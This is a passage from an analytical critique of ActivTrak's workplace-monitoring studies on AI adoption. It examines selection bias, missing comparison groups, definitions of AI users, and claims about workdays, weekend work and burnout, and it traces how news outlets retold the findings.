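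Heilman and colleagues then looked for signs that something else was responsible. If a deadline had pushed up both AI use and output across a team, an engineer's AI use should also have predicted how many pull requests their teammates completed, but it predicted differences of only 1% to 2%. ActivTrak could run a similar check on people who had not yet started using AI but worked with the 10,584 who had. If their email time also doubled in the same months, their colleagues' AI use would be a poor explanation, unless the AI users were sending them many more messages.

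Company growth could affect whole groups of employees at once. When a business buys a competitor, its employees have new colleagues to write to and new systems to run, and its managers may introduce AI as part of the same reorganisation. Some of ActivTrak's customers, such as MedRisk and Parts ASAP, have been through this. The comparison includes an average of 28 people per company, so a few large reorganisations could affect the result if the AI adopters are concentrated in the companies that went through them.

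Wider trends can account for the 5% rise in collaboration, but not for the larger increases. Collaboration in the main sample grew by 34% between 2023 and 2025. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are 180 days apart, or about a quarter of those two years, so at a steady pace collaboration would have grown by about 8% in that time. The 5% rise among people who had just adopted AI is lower, so there is no sign that their collaboration grew faster than everyone else's. This comparison is rough because most people in the main sample used AI too. The 145% rise in chat is too large to be part of a steady trend, because at that rate people would be chatting 36 times as much after two years.

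Finally, ActivTrak's software may have recorded more of people's work in the second period. Suppose Ruth's employer installed it 60 days before she first used AI, so that she had 60 days of records before adoption and 180 after. If the lab added up her hours without dividing by the number of days, her time in every program would appear to triple, even if all her days were identical. The main sample has a low average number of hours per person, so incomplete records are probably common. The lab may have excluded anyone with gaps or used daily averages, but the report mentions neither.

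A recording problem of this kind would produce the most unusual feature of ActivTrak's results, a rise in every category at once. A promotion would normally increase some activities and reduce others, because team leaders settle fewer claims. AI would have a similar mixed effect if it wrote Ruth's letters for her. Neither explanation easily accounts for an increase of at least 27% in every category, unless people also worked much longer or took far fewer breaks.

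### The missing comparison group

ActivTrak's report compares AI users with non-users on focus time, but ActivTrak has not published how much the use of email, chat or business management tools changed over the same period among people who did not adopt AI.

Researchers commonly use such a group in a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measure the change among adopters and subtract the change among similar people who did not adopt. If email time rose by 104% among adopters and by 90% among comparable colleagues, AI could explain only the 14-percentage-point difference. Counts used this method to produce the much smaller figures from Microsoft's office software.

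*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft engineers, uses a related approach. It compares engineers who used one of two AI coding tools in the week of 5 January 2026 with engineers who had not adopted them, to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have completed without the tools. Adopters completed 29.4% more than estimated in February and 20.0% more from March to the end of April. The method still depends on the two groups being similar enough to compare, but it removes any rise that both groups shared.

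### The case for ActivTrak's reading

The before-and-after design has advantages over most evidence about AI at work. ActivTrak's software records activity as it happens, so the results do not depend on people's memory or their wish to sound productive. The lab also compares each person's activity before and after they started using AI. Comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of AI with differences in occupation, ability and working habits, most of which stay the same when a person starts using it. Newport considers this method the notable part of the study and writes that it gives "clear insight into what changed".

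A busy week or a single deadline has little effect on a 180-day average, and half a year is long enough for some of the initial curiosity about a new tool to wear off. If people adopted AI on many different dates, no single event in the economy could explain all the results. With more than ten thousand people at 376 companies, individual promotions and demotions would also tend to cancel out, unless people getting more responsibility were especially likely to start using AI.

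ActivTrak can also point out that time did not fall in any of the categories. If AI had been taking over large amounts of email or administrative work, at least one of them should have shown a decrease. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that AI had already freed many hours for these employees. Elsewhere in the report, ActivTrak writes that "there is no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time", which is easier to defend than the claim that the data are unambiguous. But employees used AI for only a few minutes a day, so even a very effective tool might have freed too little time to show up in the logs, especially if they filled that time with other tasks.

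### Data that would settle the question

ActivTrak could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the average minutes per day in each category before and after adoption, and how many days it recorded for each person. These figures would show whether the 145% rise in chat meant two more minutes a day or another hour, and whether the increase came from longer days or more complete records. In its podcast article, ActivTrak similarly advises leaders to collect baselines from before AI, showing how much time employees spend on the work AI is meant to automate and in which applications.

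Monthly figures would help to separate the effect of AI from other possible causes. If Ruth's email time started rising in January and she first used AI in March, AI did not start the rise. A sudden rise in the month workers began using AI, largest among the heaviest users, would be better evidence for ActivTrak's interpretation, particularly if colleagues in the same role who adopted AI later showed no rise until they started using it. The lab would also need to know who had changed jobs in the meantime, and employers could supply that information from their staff records.

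Testing the claim about workload would also require counting the tasks people received and completed. The most convincing test would give AI to a randomly chosen half of the employees who wanted it and make the others wait six months.

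## Comparing AI users with non-users

ActivTrak has compared employees who already use AI with those who do not. It found that AI users lost focus time and, in its latest study, had workdays up to 90 minutes longer. These results depend on who counts as a user and, because ActivTrak has not published a randomised trial, on how the two groups differed to begin with.

### Who counts as an AI user

In March 2026, ActivTrak reported that 80% of employees used AI tools and wrote of "near universal adoption". Five months later, the company's chief executive called AI users a minority, at 43%, in *ActivTrak CEO*, a commentary for Fortune (Farris, 2026). Her figure comes from a study in which the Productivity Lab followed 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

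The March report does not define an AI user. ActivTrak's glossary for AI Insights counts anyone with at least some AI activity in the selected period, and its glossary for a related product adds "regardless of depth". The 43% figure follows the same rule, since it includes people who use AI only sporadically. The lab did not require heavier use for the August figure, so that cannot explain why it is lower.

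The length of the period probably explains much of the difference. The 80% appears to cover everyone who used AI at some point in 2025, and the 43% covers a single quarter. Someone who tried a chatbot in February and never returned would be a user for the year but not for the spring. Altemus found that 82.2% of AI users in one quarter were still users in the next. If the share of users stayed at 43%, about 7.7% of all employees would stop using AI each quarter and as many would start. Over a year, the share who had used it at least once could reach:

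43% + 3 × 7.7% ≈ 66%

That is an upper limit, because some of the people starting to use AI would be returning users, and it is still 14 percentage points below 80%. Some of the remaining gap could come from which tools were counted. According to ActivTrak, its AI Insights dashboards count a standalone tool such as ChatGPT only if the employer has classified it as productive and put it in an AI category. If the August study followed this rule, it counted people who used AI without their employer's approval as non-users. Either way, the two figures are not evidence that AI use nearly halved in six months.

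AI use rose from 53% of employees in 2023 to 80% in 2025, an increase of 27 percentage points, or about half of the 2023 share. ActivTrak's press release gives the relative increase, "up 52%". A reader who mistook that for percentage points would conclude that only 28% of employees used AI in 2023.

ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), the press release for the previous edition, reports that 58% of employees used AI, up 107%. This implies that the starting share was also 28%, by coincidence. The release does not name the starting year, but if it was 2023, the two editions' figures for that year differ by 25 percentage points.

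In surveys, too, the share of AI users depends on the definition used. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 12% of US workers used AI daily, 26% used it at least a few times a week and 49% never used it. AI users could therefore be 12%, 26% or about half of the workers surveyed.

### Two falls of 9% in focus

ActivTrak reported in March that AI users' daily focus time had fallen by 9%, and that the length of focused sessions had also fallen by 9% among all workers.

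| Measure | Group | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus time per day | AI users | Down 23 minutes (9%) |
| Focus time per day | Non-users | Virtually none |
| Focus time per day | All employees | Down 4 minutes (2%) |
| Average focused session | All employees | From 14 min 23 s to 13 min 7 s (9%) |

Fortune cited the shorter focused sessions as a sign that employees had sacrificed deep thinking to fit in the tasks that grew after they adopted AI. But the average session length includes people who never used AI, and it doesn't measure total focus time, which barely changed. Subtracting collaboration and multitasking from productive hours leaves about 4 hours 15 minutes of focus time a day in 2023 and 4 hours 11 minutes in 2025. The average employee went from roughly 18 focused sessions a day to 19 slightly shorter ones.

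Focus efficiency, the share of total time spent in focus, fell from 63% to 60%. This was mostly because other computer time grew while focus time hardly changed.

The 23-minute fall among AI users is better evidence about AI, because a trend that affected everyone should have shown up among non-users too. But it is hard to reconcile with the average. If 80% of employees had lost 23 minutes and the rest had lost nothing, the average would have fallen by about 18 minutes instead of 4. New users joining the group could explain the mismatch only if AI users had started with almost an hour more focus time than non-users, and ActivTrak found in its 2025 edition that they had 27 minutes less. The 23-minute figure more likely covers a different period or a smaller set of people, but ActivTrak doesn't specify either.

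Part of the fall may also come from how the software defines focus. Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT to check a sentence in a letter. Within a minute she has used her word processor, the claims system and the chatbot, so the software counts that minute and the next three as multitasking. Six such checks a day would remove 24 minutes from her focus time, even if she thought only about the letter.

### The "sweet spot"

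Employees who spent 7% to 10% of their working hours in AI tools had "the highest productivity (95%) of any usage tier", according to ActivTrak. Only 3% of AI users were in this range. The company calls it the sweet spot and advises leaders to manage towards it.

The glossary does not define productivity as a percentage. The closest measure is productive efficiency, the share of total time that a person spends in productive applications, which is 95% for all employees in the same report. If the two measures are the same, people in the sweet spot were no more productive than the average employee. AI users in every other tier scored lower, so non-users must have scored at least 95% for the overall average to be 95%. Rounding could hide small differences between the groups, but one percentage point of total time is only about four minutes a day.

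ActivTrak might instead have meant capacity, its term for productive hours as a percentage of expected productive hours, but the result would be much the same. The average employee's 6 hours 36 minutes is 94% of the default seven-hour goal, so a score of 95% would mean about three more productive minutes a day.

Both measures count time in an approved AI tool as productive. Suppose Ruth spends 20 minutes of her day reading a newspaper site, and her productive efficiency is 92%. If she spent those minutes asking ChatGPT about holiday destinations instead, it would rise to 97%. People in the sweet spot may still use AI well, but a score of 95% does not show that they get more done.

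### Stages of AI use and healthy utilisation

For the August study, the lab grouped employees into stages by how often they used AI and how much of their productive time they spent using it. The table slightly simplifies the criteria in ActivTrak's glossary and gives results from Altemus for the second quarter of 2026.

| Stage | Use of AI | Share of employees | Healthy utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
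| 0: no usage | None | 57% | 69.2% |
| 1: research assistance | On fewer than half of workdays, or on more of them but for at most 10% of productive time | 27% | Not published |
| 2: task execution | Every workday for at most 10% of productive time, or heavier use with few daily sessions | 14% | 75% |
| 3: workflow integration | On most or all workdays, for a large share of productive time and in more than five sessions a day | 2% | 69.4% |

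The stages are named for what people do with AI, but the software infers a person's stage from how long and how often they use it. If Ruth asked a chatbot for a recipe every working day, she would reach the "task execution" stage.

Healthy utilisation peaks at stage 2 and is almost the same at stage 3 as among non-users. Farris concludes that moderate use may be enough for most employees, and that companies pushing everyone towards the deepest stage risk higher costs with no matching benefit. This conclusion is unusually restrained for a company that sells AI measurement. It also differs from the March sweet spot, which ActivTrak defined using a different measure and a narrower range of use.

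The peak of 69% is less impressive next to the March report, in which 75% of all employees had healthy utilisation. ActivTrak also has not said whether the other 31% of stage 3 users were over their goals, which would suggest overwork, or under them, which would suggest spare capacity. A manager would need to know which before acting on the figure.

The criteria alone could produce part of the peak. Suppose Ruth uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes every working day, which puts her at stage 2. If she works a few half-days and doesn't open ChatGPT on those days, she drops to stage 1 because she no longer uses AI every workday. The half-days also lower her average productive hours. People with regular schedules are therefore more likely both to qualify for stage 2 and to meet their goals, even if AI doesn't help them.

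### From 8 extra minutes to 90

The 2025 edition used records from January 2022 to December 2024. ActivTrak reported that AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer than non-users'. Each day, AI users spent 17 minutes more on collaboration, 8 minutes more on multitasking and 27 minutes less on focus. In total, they had two minutes less productive time a day, so they did about the same amount of recorded work but divided their time differently.

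Altemus reports a different pattern in 2026, with AI users averaging 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day and non-users 6 hours 17 minutes. She also reports an average workday of 7 hours 5 minutes for stage 2 and 6 hours 46 minutes for stage 3, and concludes that "deep integration drives shorter workdays".

Those workdays are implausibly short. The average workday in the March report was 8 hours 44 minutes, and a stage 2 user with the productive time of an average AI user would have only half an hour left for lunch, breaks and everything else. The figures may be productive hours rather than workday lengths. If so, the averages for all AI users and for stages 2 and 3 imply that stage 1 users had 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time, the same as non-users. This match suggests that the figures were mislabelled, though it could be a coincidence. If they were mislabelled, the study found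 that the deepest users spent 19 minutes less in productive applications than stage 2 users, but it found nothing about the length of their workdays.

ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), released on 29 October, reports the largest gap. ActivTrak analysed 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes three tiers of AI users. Light users spent less than 10 minutes a day with AI, regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users spent more than 45 minutes over at least five sessions.

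| Measure | AI users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average workday | 8.4 to 9.1 hours | Non-users: 7.6 hours |
| Share of workday outside scheduled hours | Heavy users: 32.3% | Non-users: 31.9% |
| Switches between applications per hour | Heavy users: 1.1 | Non-users: 0.95 |
| Average uninterrupted focus session | Heavy users: 37.8 minutes | Light users: 48.2 minutes |

The "up to" in the title covers a wide range, from 48 to 90 minutes. It would be natural to assume that heavy users had the longest days, but the other results suggest otherwise. Heavy users worked 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, more outside scheduled hours than non-users. If the percentages in the table are shares of the workday, the heavy users' workday *h*, in hours, follows from:

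0.323 × *h* − 0.319 × 7.6 = 0.3

This gives about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range, so the 9.1-hour days would belong to light or regular users. An effect of AI on working time should normally grow with use, but here it would be smaller for the people who used AI most. Even light users had workdays at least 48 minutes longer than non-users'. If AI caused this difference, each minute with AI would have to add almost five minutes to the day.

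Heavy AI users switch only slightly more often than non-users, about nine times a day compared with seven. Office workers change windows far more often than that, so the lab must have counted something narrower.

How people reached the AI mattered more than whether they used it. Those who used AI built into their main work application switched programs 0.6 times an hour, less often than non-users, while those who used AI in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times, Tech Times UK reported. ActivTrak calls the effort of moving between separate programs a "swivel-chair tax". The pattern makes sense, although people with built-in AI may also have jobs they can do mostly in one program.

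The October study compares the focus sessions of heavy and light AI users, so it does not show that AI users concentrate for shorter stretches than non-users. It also cannot have used the same measure as in March, when the average session lasted 13 minutes. One of ActivTrak's glossaries says focused time typically consists of sessions above a threshold, for example 30 minutes. If the October study left out shorter sessions, that would explain why even heavy users averaged almost three times the March figure.

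### How selection can produce these gaps

Gabriela Mauch, who heads the Productivity Lab, said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". In *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, Gil (2026) offers other explanations, including that employees who already worked long hours may be more likely to adopt AI. This would be *selection*, a difference caused by who adopts AI rather than by AI's effect on their work.

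Evidence from ActivTrak's own customers suggests that whether employees use AI depends partly on their job. Aldrete, in *The ActivTrak AI Adoption Maturity Model*, describes a financial services company that gave all its banking departments the same AI tools. The share of employees who did not use them was 20% in risk management, 25% in wealth management and 45% in retail banking.

Suppose that two of these departments have 100 employees each, that risk managers have nine-hour workdays and retail bankers have seven-hour ones, and that AI doesn't affect anyone's hours.

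| Department | Workday | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 h | 80 | 20 |
| Retail banking | 7 h | 55 | 45 |
| Average workday | | 8 h 11 min | 7 h 37 min |

AI users' workdays average 34 minutes longer than non-users', although users and non-users in the same department go home at the same time. The gap exists because risk managers, who work longer days, make up 59% of users and only 31% of non-users.

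Part-time staff can widen the gap between AI users and non-users. If we add 30 people who work five-hour days, and only six of them use AI, the gap grows to 68 minutes. That is well within the range of the October study, and again AI has caused none of it. People who work short hours may use AI less because they have fewer tasks to try it on.

The way the software measures a workday adds to the problem. A branch employee who serves customers at a counter until three and then logs in for two hours has a recorded workday of two hours. People in jobs like this also tend to use AI less. Gallup found that 33% of employees in retail, 37% in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing, all industries with many frontline workers, used AI at work. The October study covered only knowledge workers, which should reduce this effect but would not remove differences between a part-time bookkeeper and a management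 consultant, for example.

Seniority may also affect the comparison. According to Salesforce's *UK workers who use AI daily report an 82% increase in productivity*, 43% of executives use AI every day, compared with 35% of senior managers and 23% of middle managers. Salesforce sells AI software and so has an interest in reporting high figures, but not obviously in reporting higher figures for one rank than another. If executives also have longer days and more meetings, comparing AI users with non-users will partly mean comparing executives with the people who report to them. This would show more collaboration and less focus among AI users, as the 2025 edition did.

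Altemus argues that AI users' 17-minute lead in productive time must be structural because it stayed the same for three quarters. A stable lead counts against the idea that people briefly worked more because AI was new. But selection would also produce a stable lead if AI users tend to hold jobs with more productive time, since people rarely change occupations from one quarter to the next. The number of stage 3 users rose by 36% between the first and second quarters. They were too few for this to move the average much, so the stable lead cannot settle whether AI use causes the difference.

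Selection can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. In a customer service organisation that Aldrete describes, utilisation was high among non-users and fell as people reached stages 1 and 2. He interprets the fall as employees handing low-value work to AI before their managers had found a use for the freed time. If he is right, AI reduced recorded hours in one job, and an average across many companies could hide that reduction because it also includes managers and analysts, who work longer days.

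ActivTrak probably already has the data to narrow the possible explanations. It could compare users and non-users with the same job, employer and contracted hours, and publish how long the users' workdays were before they started using AI. If those workdays were already 90 minutes longer than non-users', AI did not lengthen them.

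## Hours, workload, output and stress

The March report also describes how work changed between 2023 and 2025 for everyone in ActivTrak's main sample, including people who never used AI. The average workday became slightly shorter, people spent more of it in work applications, and fewer of them far exceeded their goals for productive hours. AI may have contributed to these changes, but so may layoffs, return-to-office rules and changes in ActivTrak's sample.

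"Working more" can mean working longer hours, having a larger workload, working more intensely or producing more, and none of these necessarily increases stress. If Ruth's insurer gave her two extra claims a day and she skipped her breaks to settle them, her workload, intensity and output would rise, but her workday would be no longer. If she left the extra claims unfinished, only her workload would rise, though she might feel worse.

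### A slightly shorter workday

ActivTrak found that the average workday shortened by nine minutes, or 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. In 2025 people started at 7:48 a.m. on average, 14 minutes earlier than in 2023, which implies that they stopped about 23 minutes earlier, at roughly 4:30 p.m.

The workday may have stopped shrinking before 2025. ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2025), the previous edition of the report, found that the workday was already down to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2024, 36 minutes shorter than in 2022. The two editions use different samples, but together they provide no evidence that the workday shrank in 2025, the year in which most people used AI.

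Employees who split a day between home and the office had the longest workdays of any group, at 9 hours 45 minutes, but the least productive time.

*Benchmark Your Workforce* (2026), ActivTrak's guide for customers using the report, confuses the workday with time at a screen. It tells employers to compare the 8-hour 44-minute workday with their staff's daily screen time, which leaves out breaks. Screen time in the main sample averaged only about 6 hours 57 minutes, so an employer with average staff would conclude that their days were almost two hours shorter than the benchmark. The guide lists such a shortfall as a possible sign of disengagement.

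### Weekend work

The most striking increases in the report are for weekends. Productive hours "per worker" rose 46% on Saturdays, from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, and 58% on Sundays, from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes. People who worked on Saturdays started at 7:11 a.m. on average, almost an hour and a half earlier than in 2023.

"Per worker" here means per person who worked that day. The average employee plainly does not work four and a half hours every Saturday, and the guide describes the figures as covering "a subset of employees who work weekends". Total weekend work also depends on the size of that subset, which the March report does not give. Suppose that 5% of a company's 1,000 employees worked on a typical Saturday in 2023:

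| Share working on Saturday | People | Average time each | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: 5% | 50 | 3 h 10 min | 158 h | |
| 2025: 3.4% | 34 | 4 h 37 min | 157 h | Almost none |
| 2025: 5% | 50 | 4 h 37 min | 231 h | +46% |
| 2025: 7% | 70 | 4 h 37 min | 323 h | +104% |

All three outcomes for 2025 fit the published 46%. The average can rise even if nobody works longer. If Ruth works one hour on Saturdays and her manager works six, their average is three and a half hours. If Ruth then stops, the average for people who work on Saturdays rises to six hours, although total Saturday work falls by an hour.

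Older figures suggest that few employees work at weekends. Fortune (2023), citing ActivTrak, reported that 5% did in 2022. The previous edition also gives 5% for 2024, up 9% from the year before, counting anyone who worked at least two hours on one or both days. If the share was still about 5% in 2025 and all these people worked on both days, the longer weekend hours would average less than nine minutes a week across all employees, compared with 95 minutes for 19 extra productive minutes on each of five weekdays.

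ActivTrak has described the weekend results in incompatible ways. Its press release said that "weekend work increased more than 40%", which most readers would take to mean total weekend work. The report adds that this "isn’t a story about a small group of workaholics", but the figure is an average among people who worked weekends, so it can't show how many people did. The guide says more cautiously that the rise "doesn’t necessarily mean the workweek is getting longer".

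The report also warns that "edge cases around timezone conversion may exist" in its average start and end times for Saturdays and Sundays. By default, ActivTrak's dashboards use one time zone for a whole company. If a company uses Sydney time and an employee in California works from eight to five on a Friday, the dashboard could show nine hours of Saturday work starting in the middle of the night, because it is already Saturday in Sydney. According to ActivTrak's *Product Update* (2026), the company began offering reports in each employee's own time zone on 31 March 2026, after the study came out, to remove "split-day distortions".

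If the lab used the default setting, such cases would affect the weekend hours as well as the start times. They would explain part of the increase only if they became more common between 2023 and 2025. The previous edition based its weekend figures on a separate sample of 45,439 people from companies that each operated in a single time zone. The March report lists no such sample.

### How a shorter day can be denser

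Although the workday shrank, productive hours rose by 5%, to 6 hours 36 minutes a day. Collaboration grew by 34% and multitasking by 12%. Converted into minutes, the changes look like this:

| Part of the average workday | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 39 min | 52 min | +13 min |
| Multitasking | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 33 min | +10 min |
| Focus | 4 h 15 min | 4 h 11 min | −4 min |
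| **All productive hours** | **6 h 17 min** | **6 h 36 min** | **+19 min** |
| Everything else | 2 h 36 min | 2 h 08 min | −28 min |
| **Workday** | **8 h 53 min** | **8 h 44 min** | **−9 min** |

The 28 added minutes came out of "everything else", which includes lunch, breaks, non-work websites and any work away from the computer. All of the added time went to meetings, messages and switching between applications. Productive time rose from 71% to 76% of the workday.

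Density also depends on what the software can record. If Ruth's weekly team meeting moves from a conference room to Zoom, an hour moves from "everything else" to collaboration, and her day looks denser although she attends the same meeting. Employees who work mostly from home logged 1 hour 13 minutes of collaboration a day, compared with 30 minutes for those who are always in the office and can talk without a computer. Collaboration rose by only 13 minutes, so a modest shift from in-person conversations to calls and chat could account for much of the increase.

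The rise in multitasking is also smaller than it sounds. ActivTrak normally counts the three minutes after a burst of switching as multitasking too, so ten extra minutes amount to two or three more bursts a day. People also spent longer in work applications, which gave them more time in which to switch. Multitasking rose from about 13 to 14 minutes per productive hour. This is some evidence that work became more intense, but not that it changed dramatically.

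The logs give no direct information about workload. Ruth's productive time could rise by 19 minutes for several reasons:

- Her manager gives her more claims, and she shortens her lunch to settle them.
- She has the same number of claims but shortens her lunch to get home earlier.
- She has fewer claims, but a new claims system takes longer to load each file.

Her day becomes denser in all three cases, but her workload rises only in the first. The report nevertheless introduces its findings under the heading "The Workday Is Shrinking. The Workload Isn’t." ActivTrak measured the shorter workday but inferred the workload from time spent in applications, which would have grown in the same way if people had taken shorter breaks.

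### Productive hours and output

ActivTrak did not measure output, such as claims settled, sales made or code delivered. It still describes the longer productive hours and shorter workday as "more output in less time". *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), ActivTrak's summary of the report, states that "Output is up."

ActivTrak has equated computer activity with output before. *New Research Indicates Large-Scale Employee Underperformance* (Sibayan, 2025) reported the company's 2025 announcement that businesses were getting only 87% of the output they expected, a finding that also came from records of computer activity.

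Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, studied more than 10,000 skilled professionals at a large Indian IT services company before and during the coronavirus pandemic. After switching to working from home, the employees worked longer, including 18% more outside normal business hours, but their average output fell slightly, so output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. One important reason was that they spent more time on meetings and coordination and had far fewer uninterrupted hours.

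ActivTrak found more time in work applications, more collaboration and shorter stretches of concentration, which partly resembles what Gibbs and colleagues found among people working from home during the pandemic. Those conditions differ from using office software in 2025, so output may not have fallen in ActivTrak's sample. But with 5% more productive hours, total output rises only if output per hour falls by less than about 4.8%. If output per hour fell by 8%, the low end of what Gibbs and colleagues found, total output would be about 3% lower, and ActivTrak's measures would still show a gain.

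Measured productive time can also fall when a worker gets more done. Suppose Ruth spends 90 minutes a day emailing claimants about missing documents. She starts calling them from a desk phone instead, which takes 45 minutes, and uses the other 45 to settle one more claim. ActivTrak's software would probably count most of the call time as inactive because she isn't using her keyboard or mouse. Her recorded productive time would fall from 6 hours 45 minutes to about 6 hours.

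### Burnout and disengagement risk

Most of the report's measures of wellbeing improved. In 2022, ActivTrak described what its burnout label measures as "hours-based burnout". That name is more accurate because the measure compares productive hours with a goal.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy utilisation | 66% | 75% |
| Overutilised | 12% | 7% |
| Underutilised | 22% | 18% |
| Burnout risk (overutilised more than 75% of the time) | About 6% | 5% |
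| Disengagement risk (underutilised more than 75% of the time) | 19% | 23% |

Burnout risk fell by 22% in relative terms, or between one and two percentage points. These figures cannot support a claim that stress rose. If long hours are a sign of strain, fewer people showed it. Disengagement risk rose, but that measure is based on having too few recorded hours, which does not necessarily indicate strain.

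The figures cannot rule out rising stress either. Ruth's caseload could double and angry claimants could fill her inbox, but if she still had 6 hours 45 minutes of productive time, her utilisation would remain healthy. The switching and interruptions that increased over these years could also be stressful without making anyone's day longer. ActivTrak concedes in its guide that more productivity "doesn’t mean less stress or greater well-being", citing other organisations' surveys rather than its own logs.

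The labels also depend on having a suitable goal. On ActivTrak's cheaper plans, the default goal applies to every employee, so the "employer's goal" may be one that ActivTrak chose. A part-time bookkeeper who works four hours a day would be labelled underutilised every day unless someone set her a lower goal. In education, 64% of employees were labelled at risk of disengagement, almost three times the overall share. Many of them probably spend most of their day teaching, away from a computer.

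People who worked only from home had the highest average productive time, at 7 hours 1 minute, but 32% of people who worked only in an office were overutilised, at least twice the share in any other group. Either the office workers' employers set lower goals, or some of the office workers had very long days that the average does not show.

Changes in the goals could explain part of the trend. ActivTrak raised its default goal for new accounts from six hours to seven on 6 November 2024. In the same quarter, according to the previous edition, the number of overutilised employees fell by 60% from the quarter before. ActivTrak suggested that this could be a "pivot toward more sustainable work patterns", but such a large change in three months would be surprising. Accounts opened after 6 November are very unlikely to have caused the fall alone, since the data for that edition ended six weeks later.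 The new default could explain the fall if the lab or existing customers also adopted the higher goal.

Higher goals would reduce the share of overutilised employees and increase disengagement risk, and the March report found both. But they should also have increased the share of underutilised employees, which fell from 22% to 18%. Goals are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they did stay the same, people's hours must have become more alike, as in this example with a seven-hour goal and the default 20% margin:

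| Employee | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 h 45 min, healthy | 6 h 45 min, healthy |
| Her manager | 8 h 30 min, overutilised | 8 h, healthy |
| A colleague | 4 h 30 min, underutilised | 6 h, healthy |
| Average | 6 h 35 min | 6 h 55 min |

Everyone ends up in the healthy range, yet the average rises by 20 minutes, close to the 19 that ActivTrak recorded. Burnout risk can therefore fall without people working less on average.

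### Did overload ease while capacity went unused?

ActivTrak interprets these results to mean that employers succeeded in reducing overload, but few found a use for "the capacity that freed up", so more employees had too little to do. The company calls disengagement the next workforce crisis.

The first half of this account fits the data reasonably well, since the share of overutilised employees fell by 42%. The second half depends almost entirely on disengagement risk. ActivTrak defines *unused capacity* as expected productive hours, by default seven a day, minus actual productive hours. By this measure, the average employee's unused capacity fell by almost half, from 43 minutes a day in 2023 to 24 in 2025, and fewer employees were underutilised.

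The rise in disengagement risk is also difficult to reconcile with the fall in underutilisation. If 23% of employees were underutilised for at least three-quarters of the time, they alone would make up 17.25 percentage points of the average underutilised share:

23% × 0.75 = 17.25%

If the 18% share reported for 2025 is a daily average, everyone else could have fallen short of their goals on only a few days a year, which is hard to believe. The lab may have calculated the two measures for different groups or periods. The previous edition also put disengagement risk at 21% in 2024, while the March report implies about 19%. If the older figure is right, half of the increase since 2023 had already happened by 2024.

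ActivTrak also says that AI adds to workloads and that there is no evidence yet that it frees capacity. This does not strictly contradict its account of spare capacity. Employers could have reduced overload by hiring people or sharing work more evenly, even as AI added work. Or AI could have given its users more to do while other employees had less.

Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the utilisation figures. The shares of overutilised and underutilised employees both shrank, but both should have grown if AI users were taking on more work while others ran out of it. AI users also spent 9% more days in healthy utilisation than non-users, so they do not seem to be the overloaded part of the workforce.

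The size of the claimed effect is also a problem. The smallest increase ActivTrak reported for any category was 27%. If all of an average employee's work had grown that much from its 2023 level, productive hours would have reached almost eight a day, which is within the healthy range for a seven-hour goal but above it for a six-hour one. With so many people adopting AI over the period, overutilisation should have become more common, unless something else reduced it faster.

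By July 2026, the Productivity Lab was describing AI quite differently. Altemus wrote that, for the 2% of employees who used AI most deeply, the data suggested "the exact opposite" of the feared "treadmill of overwork". Her evidence was that these employees had shorter workdays than moderate users, though the workday figures may actually be productive hours, and that their utilisation was about as healthy as non-users'. The March claim about workloads was based instead on time spent in each type of application, which can rise while utilisation stays healthy. If an employee's productive time rose from 5 hours 45 minutes to 6 hours 45 minutes after she started using AI, her application times would show an extra hour of work, but her utilisation would be healthy both before and after.

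## How news outlets reported the findings

News articles about ActivTrak's report in March 2026 generally reported that AI had made work more intense, as ActivTrak had already said in its press release. Some writers also described strain, burnout and longer days, which the company's data did not show, and left out its findings of a shorter workday and lower burnout risk.

### From the press release to the retellings

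ActivTrak issued the release on 11 March. The Wall Street Journal's article, "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense", came out the same day, according to ActivTrak's list of its news coverage. The article includes a comment from Gabriela Mauch, head of the Productivity Lab, that is not in the release, so the company probably briefed the newspaper beforehand.

Small details show whether later writers worked from the release or the Journal's article. The release gives a sample of 163,638 employees and separate increases for email (104%) and chat (145%). The Journal combined the increases, writing that time on "email, messaging and chat apps more than doubled", as Newport quotes it. Writers who followed the Journal usually repeat the combined figure, round the sample to 164,000 and quote Mauch's comment.

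Two trade publications based their reports on the release. Williams's (2026) article for IT Brief New Zealand, *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, kept the release's exact figures and most of its findings. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* reprinted the release's opening almost word for word.

Other outlets relied on the Journal. On 12 March, the business magazine Entrepreneur ran a short item by Jonathan Small, *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*. Landymore credited the Journal throughout *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, an article on the technology site Futurism. The financial news company Benzinga summarized the Journal's article in a video, and Newport discussed the article in his newsletter.

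ForkLog, a bitcoin news site that publishes in Russian and English, quoted Mauch's comment to the Journal in *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption*. It also printed ActivTrak's charts and figures on how many months people kept using AI, which suggests that its writers had seen the full report. The quotation seems to have been translated into Russian and back into English. According to Landymore, Mauch told the Journal that "that's where the creep is likely to happen". ForkLog's version, still in quotation marks, omits "likely" and reads "This is where the unnoticed task expansion occurs".

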